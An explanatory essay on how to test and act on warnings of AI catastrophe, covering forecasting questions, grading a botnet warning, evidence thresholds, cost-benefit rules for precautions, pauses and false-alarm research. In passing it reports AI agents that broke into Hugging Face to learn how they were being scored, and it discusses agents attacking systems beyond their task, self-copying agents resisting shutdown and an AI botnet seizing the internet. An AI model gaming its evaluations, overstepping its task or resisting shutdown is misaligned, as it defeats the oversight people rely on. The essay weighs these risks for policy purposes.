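For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. Each named a plausible event that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction, then imagined that it had happened and named a later event that would change the estimate again. These events form a branching tree. The researchers turned them into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much they would learn from the answer to each one.

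On the scale they used, a question that revealed for certain whether AI would cause extinction would score 100%. The best question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 while the authorities responded ineffectively. Another, which scored 3.6%, was whether AI systems in some country would by 2030 shut people out of ordinary life on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of adults from voting. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

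The sample was only eight people, all relatively sceptical about extinction. The low scores also show that they would learn little from any one event before 2050. Someone who wants to test a warning sooner will learn more from several modestly informative events than from looking for a decisive one.

### Grading the botnet warning

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 warns about a more capable version of the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei writes of his "worry" that in 6 to 12 months these agents "could be capable" of seizing control of "the entire internet" through a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under a single controller), "potentially" doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

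Unlike most warnings, his gives clear dates, but the rest commits him to very little. "Could" covers any chance above zero, so he would not be wrong if the chance were 1%. Vague words also mean different things to different readers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

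The word "capable" makes Amodei's warning a claim about what AI could do, rather than what will happen. If September 2027 passes without a giant botnet, he can truthfully say that he never predicted one. A swarm may have been able to build it, but the companies kept their agents under control, as he is asking them to do. A critic who then says the prediction failed would be misreading it, as would a supporter who says an ordinary cyberattack confirmed it.

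The warning can be graded only if it is split into questions with definite answers. Here are four, all to be answered on 12 September 2027. The percentages are invented because the essay gives none.

| Question | Worried view | Sceptical view | If yes, favours worry by | If no, favours scepticism by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: in a sealed test, do AI agents take over most of a network of 10,000 varied computers and hold it for three days against people trying to remove them? | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
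| Disobedience: do at least 100 agents with their usual safeguards attack systems outside their task? | 50% | 20% | 2.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Event: do disobedient agents control a botnet of a million devices on the open internet for a week? | 5% | 0.5% | 10 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| Damage: does one such botnet cause $100 billion of damage? | 1% | 0.1% | 10 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

The last two questions are closest to what people fear, but researchers would learn almost nothing from a "no" to either. Any answer to the first two would be informative. The question about ability also addresses the preparedness paradox, because researchers can test in a sealed network what agents could do without restraints. If nobody runs the test, the question should be void, because agents may have the ability even though nobody has tested for it.

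A yes to the first question would make Amodei's worry about "the entire internet" more plausible but would not prove it, because the real internet has far more kinds of machines and far more people defending them.

Precise wording has a drawback too, because it can exclude relevant events. In the LEAP survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the American government suspended Fable 5. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the model. It was strong evidence about whether governments would intervene, but the forecast was still open. Two judges, one chosen by each side, could agree in advance how to treat such near misses.

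It is too early to score Amodei's warning, and as published it will be almost impossible to score even when the time comes. He could make it easier to score by giving his own probabilities for questions like these before March.

### Results that should change the worry

The same method works for the whole worry, as long as each result bears on a particular premise. Any thresholds are partly arbitrary, but people on both sides can agree on them before the results arrive. These are reasonable candidates:

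| Premise | Would raise the worry | Would lower it | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | METR's 80% time horizon doubles at least every four months through 2027 | it takes a year or more to double | METR |
| Speed | AI does more than half of the research at a leading AI company, and progress accelerates | AI's share of the research grows, but progress does not accelerate | evaluators working inside the companies |
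| Lag | regulators first learn of most serious incidents from journalists or victims | regulators learn of most of them from their own checks or from reports made on time | the EU's AI Office and American state regulators, with journalists' lists as a check |
| Harm | Americans report more than $50 billion of cybercrime losses for 2028 | they report less than $35 billion | the FBI |
| Harm | large groups of agents attack outside systems during ordinary use | two years pass without such an attack, although people use many more agents | developers, outside evaluators and the companies attacked |
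| Irreversibility | in sealed tests, agents keep copying themselves after a week of attempts to stop them | defenders regularly stop the agents and restore every system within a day | Britain's AI Security Institute and national cybersecurity agencies |

The threshold for AI research comes from the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, who advise governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans. Another such event would be AI completing, on its own, software projects that last several weeks.

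The LEAP experts' median forecasts for reported cybercrime losses in 2028 are $35 billion if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. The FBI already collects data on these losses, and no AI company controls it. But the totals include frauds that involve no AI, and losses more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a high total in 2028 would be only modest evidence that AI was causing the losses.

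The results may support one premise and weaken another. For example, if time horizons keep doubling every four months but regulators catch most incidents early, a person should become more confident in the speed premise and less confident in the lag premise.

Irreversibility is the hardest premise to test. If defenders restore a test network within a day, they have shown that they can repair damage of that kind and size, but a larger attack might also disable the backups or the power supply. If they fail, society could still recover, though more slowly, by replacing the machines. A sealed test can show whether one route to permanent harm is open, but it can't rule out the others.

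#### Measures that become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. If a regulator judges companies by how many incidents they report, the companies have a reason to call fewer things incidents. The number will then fall even if the systems are no safer. A regulator can limit this by investigating a random sample of cases itself and counting the incidents that companies left out.

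Tests of ability have the same weakness, because companies can train their models to do well on them. Sarma and colleagues recommend some tests with new questions every month and others whose questions stay secret. Even a secret test may fail if the AI system can find out how the test works. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

The companies also hold much of the data. Only they can directly measure how much of their research AI is doing, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most important early sign of a sudden acceleration. A company that publishes this figure when others don't may help its competitors or attract regulators, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies agree on a common standard of measurement or that governments arrange one. The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside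 every leading company could check the figures, since their job would include reporting incidents and examining how companies train their models.

Some evidence is outside the companies' control. Victims can be useful witnesses, as Hugging Face was. Insurers could count AI-related claims. People who doubt the alarm can also run their own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor helped start CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks that ordinary benchmarks leave out. If CRUX and METR both found that AI's abilities had jumped, or both found that they had stalled, neither side could easily blame the choice of test.

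When a company refuses to release a figure, worried people may suspect that the figure is alarming. The refusal supports that suspicion only to the extent that the company would have released a reassuring figure. Refusal is a bad sign if the company regularly publishes good safety results, but a company that keeps nearly everything secret from competitors would have withheld the figure either way.

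## When is it reasonable to act before a warning can be checked?

A government has to decide while Anna's and Ben's estimates are both still plausible, because it would take 320 years to learn which is better. But a sound decision doesn't always need a well-calibrated forecast. The couple who paid $500 to hire a tent and avoid $5,000 of rain damage only needed to know that the chance of rain was above 10%. If their forecaster said 60% when she should have said 30%, they were still right to hire the tent.

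### The rule

Many precautions prevent only part of a loss. The rule for these is to act if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the precaution prevents, and C is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose L is 1,000, r is 0.1 and C is 1. If the harm is coming, the precaution saves 100, so it is worth taking whenever p is above 1%. A government that acts on 100 separate warnings, each with a 1% chance of being true, spends 100 and can expect to save 100, because on average one warning will be true. If each warning has a 2% chance of being true, the government still spends 100 but can expect to save 200, so its policy is sound even though about 98 of the 100 warnings will be false alarms.

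Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain why healthy people feel so much needless anxiety and pain. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If the chance were exactly 1% each time, 99 of every 100 escapes would be unnecessary. The principle is named after smoke detectors, which people tolerate even though burnt toast sets them off. Nesse adds that better information reduces false alarms without reducing safety.

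Data from volcanoes can help answer this question. The 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan killed 63 people. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) calculated what would have happened if officials had closed the mountain's trails whenever a computer model detected suspicious tremors. The closures would have avoided about 90% of the losses, with 40 false alarms. The calculation covers a single eruption and assumes that everyone would have obeyed. At Ruapehu in New Zealand, where no eruption in the period studied killed anybody, closures would have cost more than doing nothing, so a sound precaution can look like a waste of money for years.

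The principle shows that frequent false alarms can be acceptable when people lose little by responding to them. Closing a hiking trail meets that condition, but stopping AI development for ten years would not.

### Huge losses and tiny probabilities

If L is large enough, the rule recommends action however small p is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal another 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, so he hands over the wallet.

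Pascal had a good answer earlier in the story, when the mugger was offering only money. He thought there was perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring back ten times the wallet's value, but a much lower chance that he would bring back 2,000 times as much. If the probability falls as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise is no more attractive. But *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the story without magic. The mugger now wants a pint of beer, and his argument relies on the tiny chance that an everyday act will change humanity's long-term future.

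Most estimates of the danger from AI are not tiny in this sense. People routinely insure themselves against risks as small as the 0.38% chance that superforecasters gave to extinction from AI by 2100. The argument becomes a mugging when someone multiplies a negligible r by all the people who might ever live. Suppose that number is 10 quadrillion, the risk of extinction is 1%, and a conference would remove a billionth of that risk. The conference would then save 100,000 lives on average, but only 0.08 of a life if we count just the 8 billion people alive today. A proposal that passes only when all those possible future people are counted deserves suspicion, because an opponent can claim an equally tiny chance that it would make extinction more likely.

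### Whether the action would work

A precaution achieves little if the harm arrives anyway. Suppose the leading AI company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and stops work for a year. The rival reaches the same point after six months, so the pause delays the harm by six months at most, and the new leader may be less careful.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time some of Amodei's measures would buy. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and used the project's own model of AI progress:

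| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may help build the next | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He expects the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. A measure can therefore burden a company heavily and still do little for everyone else. These figures are medians of very uncertain estimates, and they measure delay, not safety, so r depends on what researchers and lawmakers do with the extra time.

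### What the remedy costs

C includes the benefits that people lose. If AI were about to prevent a million deaths a year by speeding up medical research, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. C also includes the dangers of enforcement, the subject of a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will change the job market slowly but thinks its dangers are unusual enough to justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

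Narayanan and Kapoor think each of three features makes an intervention more extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens companies that make a tool rather than the criminals who misuse it, and it relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of the normal legislative process. The American order against Fable 5, which came a month later, had all three.

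Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that such restrictions would fail. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, international inspections and sometimes military confrontation, and it was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since its main techniques are public knowledge. They think restrictions can keep a dangerous AI capability from spreading widely for a few months at most. To delay it longer, a government would have to license models, forbid companies to publish model weights and perhaps stop researchers from moving abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who favour restrictions to say in advance how far they would go.

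They also worry that the powers would outlast the danger. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive branch eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But the government expanded its surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. AI will not be the last technology that is both useful and dangerous, so each new one could add to what the government may forbid.

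Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. After the first internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at repairing it, and governments did not ration computers. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that the transition to the internet was painful, with 15-year-olds knocking major websites offline, and that the US government is bad at the patient work resilience requires. This is a serious weakness in their case, because these defences reduce harm only if someone builds them.

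#### The case for a pause

Lifland wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two governments would then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the United States can't gain much time by acting alone. They conclude that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread, but he concludes that governments need a treaty, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Such preparation also does less about the danger he fears most, a system far more capable than the people defending against it. Better software protects hospitals from hackers, but it might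 not stop such a system.

Amodei rejects a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable, and believes the right choices could make the risk very small. He and Lifland disagree largely about how long the safety research will take.

Lifland would draw the line at AI that could threaten humanity's existence, which he thinks nobody should build until researchers know "with high confidence" how to do it safely. That condition has no date, and experts have no agreed test for it. If there is a 20% chance that governments sign a treaty, a 50% chance that they keep it, and it then prevents 80% of the loss, r is only 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%. The columnist in The Irish Times who called slowing down rational also guessed that "nothing much will be done". Preventing even 8% of an enormous loss might justify the attempt, but any part of its lead that America gives up while negotiating counts against it.

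### The precautionary principle

Many people would settle the matter with the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The decision rule already implies this, since it doesn't require certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the strong version to a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. This version calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even without scientific proof, and requires the people who want to go ahead to show that the activity is safe.

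The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. In *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, he writes that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Applied to AI, the principle forbids rapid development because it might cause a catastrophe, but it also forbids a halt because that might delay life-saving medicines or let a dictatorship take the lead.

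In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) explains that people nevertheless find the precautionary principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. He attributes this to the availability heuristic, the greater weight people give to losses, and a belief that nature is more benign than technology. People also overlook how improbable a disaster is and what else a regulation will change. Someone who fears AI can check for this selective attention by listing the ways a slowdown could kill people, and an opponent can list the ways continued progress could.

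#### Keeping the option to act

Sunstein later proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the first, governments should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, partly because people underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters even at a low probability. Under the second, when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't yet know how likely or large it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later if it proves real.

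The value of an option is easy to miss because the basic rule compares acting now with never acting. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the harm would cost 1,000, and a ban would cost 100 and prevent all of it. The rule is indifferent, since 0.1 × 1,000 equals 100. Now suppose a study will reveal the truth in a year, but if the technology is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that the harm will become permanent before then. The choices look like this:

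| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ban it now | 100 |
| Never ban it | 100 |
| Wait for the study, then ban it if necessary | 50 + 5 = 55 |
| Spend 5 on monitoring that cuts the 50% to 10%, then wait | 5 + 10 + 9 = 24 |

In the third row, 50 is the expected loss from harm that becomes permanent during the year, and 5 is the expected loss from a later ban. The last row shows Sunstein's option. For AI, this option could mean training official evaluators and agreeing in advance on how to stop a model quickly.

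The only reason to wait here is that the study will settle the question. If a year of waiting brought no new information, it would only give the harm more time to become permanent.

Both waiting and regulating can also have effects that are hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, but a licensing agency may prove nearly as hard to abolish, especially if large companies come to depend on it for protection from competitors. Lawmakers can act now without making the rules permanent by passing a temporary law that lapses unless they renew it. If extinction is a real possibility, the harm from waiting could still be worse, because a society that has made a bad law can spend decades trying to repeal it.

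### What false alarms do to the next warning

A false alarm wastes a precaution, and it does further harm if it makes people ignore the next warning. Suppose each false alarm makes the public 1% less likely to respond to the next warning. After 99 false alarms, the public would be only 37% as likely to respond as at first, and a policy whose benefits just matched its harms at a threshold of 1% could do more harm than good.

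The best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, because about three in four are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed more people where false alarms were more common. A rise of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate, a typical difference between places, increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

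Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, came to a different conclusion after surveying more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Nearly 90% of warnings in the respondents' counties had been false on average, but respondents guessed about 39%. The true rate did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or made other preparations. After a false alarm they felt mostly relief, and 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning.

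Survey respondents may exaggerate how sensibly they behave, and death counts don't have that problem. But the difference in method can't be the whole explanation, because *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* also used a survey and found that people responded less where false alarms were more frequent. The effect probably exists in some circumstances, but nobody has established how large it is.

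The effect of false alarms may be larger when responding is more of a burden. *Behavioral Fatigue* cites reports of people who died in wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides because they had already evacuated for several false alarms and refused to leave again. But people can lose patience even with smoke alarms. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* describes a project in Cape Town where cooking and bathing set off the alarms so often that many households took them down.

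Staying silent does harm too. Lim and colleagues report that *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that missed tornadoes also reduced trust in the weather service. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that when American forecasters became more reluctant to issue warnings, the share of warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes they warned about fell from 75% to 58%.

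People who warn about AI can lose credibility faster than weather forecasters. A tornado warning sends people to the basement for an hour and ends the same day, but heeding a warning about AI may require years of restraint, and there may never be an all-clear. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If that doesn't happen, many listeners will remember a failed prediction, although the claim was only that it could.

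Warnings should work better when they state a probability. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found people trust and follow winter weather warnings more when the warnings include a probability. Ardid and colleagues suggest presenting volcano alerts as a sign of raised risk, like the fire-danger ratings beside forest roads, which people don't consider wrong when no fire occurs. A warning about AI could likewise state the current level of risk, the evidence for it and what would lower it.

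### Measures that make sense even if the worry is wrong

People who disagree about p can still agree on a measure if it is cheap enough. The figures in this table are invented, with L at 1,000 throughout:

| Measure | Cost (C) | Share of loss prevented (r) | Worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | 0.05 | 1% | 0.5% |
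| Better defences for hospitals and power grids | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 90-day wait before a model helps build the next | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Ten-year international halt | 60 | 50% | 12% |

With these figures, someone who puts the risk at 0.3% should support incident reports, and someone who puts it at 3% should support everything except the halt. Someone at 20% should support the halt as well, but only if it works. If one large country ignored the halt and r fell to 10%, the halt would be worth supporting only for someone who puts the risk above 60%.

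In the real debate, too, both sides could support much of the first of Amodei's three steps, which would open the companies to outside evaluators, while disagreeing about the limits on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor say both sides accept transparency, audits and legal protection for independent safety research. They also consider testing before release one of the less extraordinary interventions, since a short delay can give defenders time to prepare. Lifland supports risk assessments, public disclosure of serious incidents, mandatory outside tests and giving evaluators nearly as much access as employees.

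If the worry is wrong, incident reports and evaluations will have taken some staff time and leaked a few secrets. They will also have produced evidence that it was wrong, such as years of reports with no serious incident that the companies had failed to control. If the worry is right, they will show that sooner and make a stricter measure easier to justify. But a badly run audit can falsely reassure people, and a reporting rule written for giant companies can burden small ones.

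A long halt is the worst option if the worry is wrong. Patients would wait longer for treatments, and other countries might take the lead. Researchers could still study existing models, but nobody would build the more capable systems whose behaviour might show that the halt was unnecessary. Its supporters could therefore keep believing that it had prevented a disaster.
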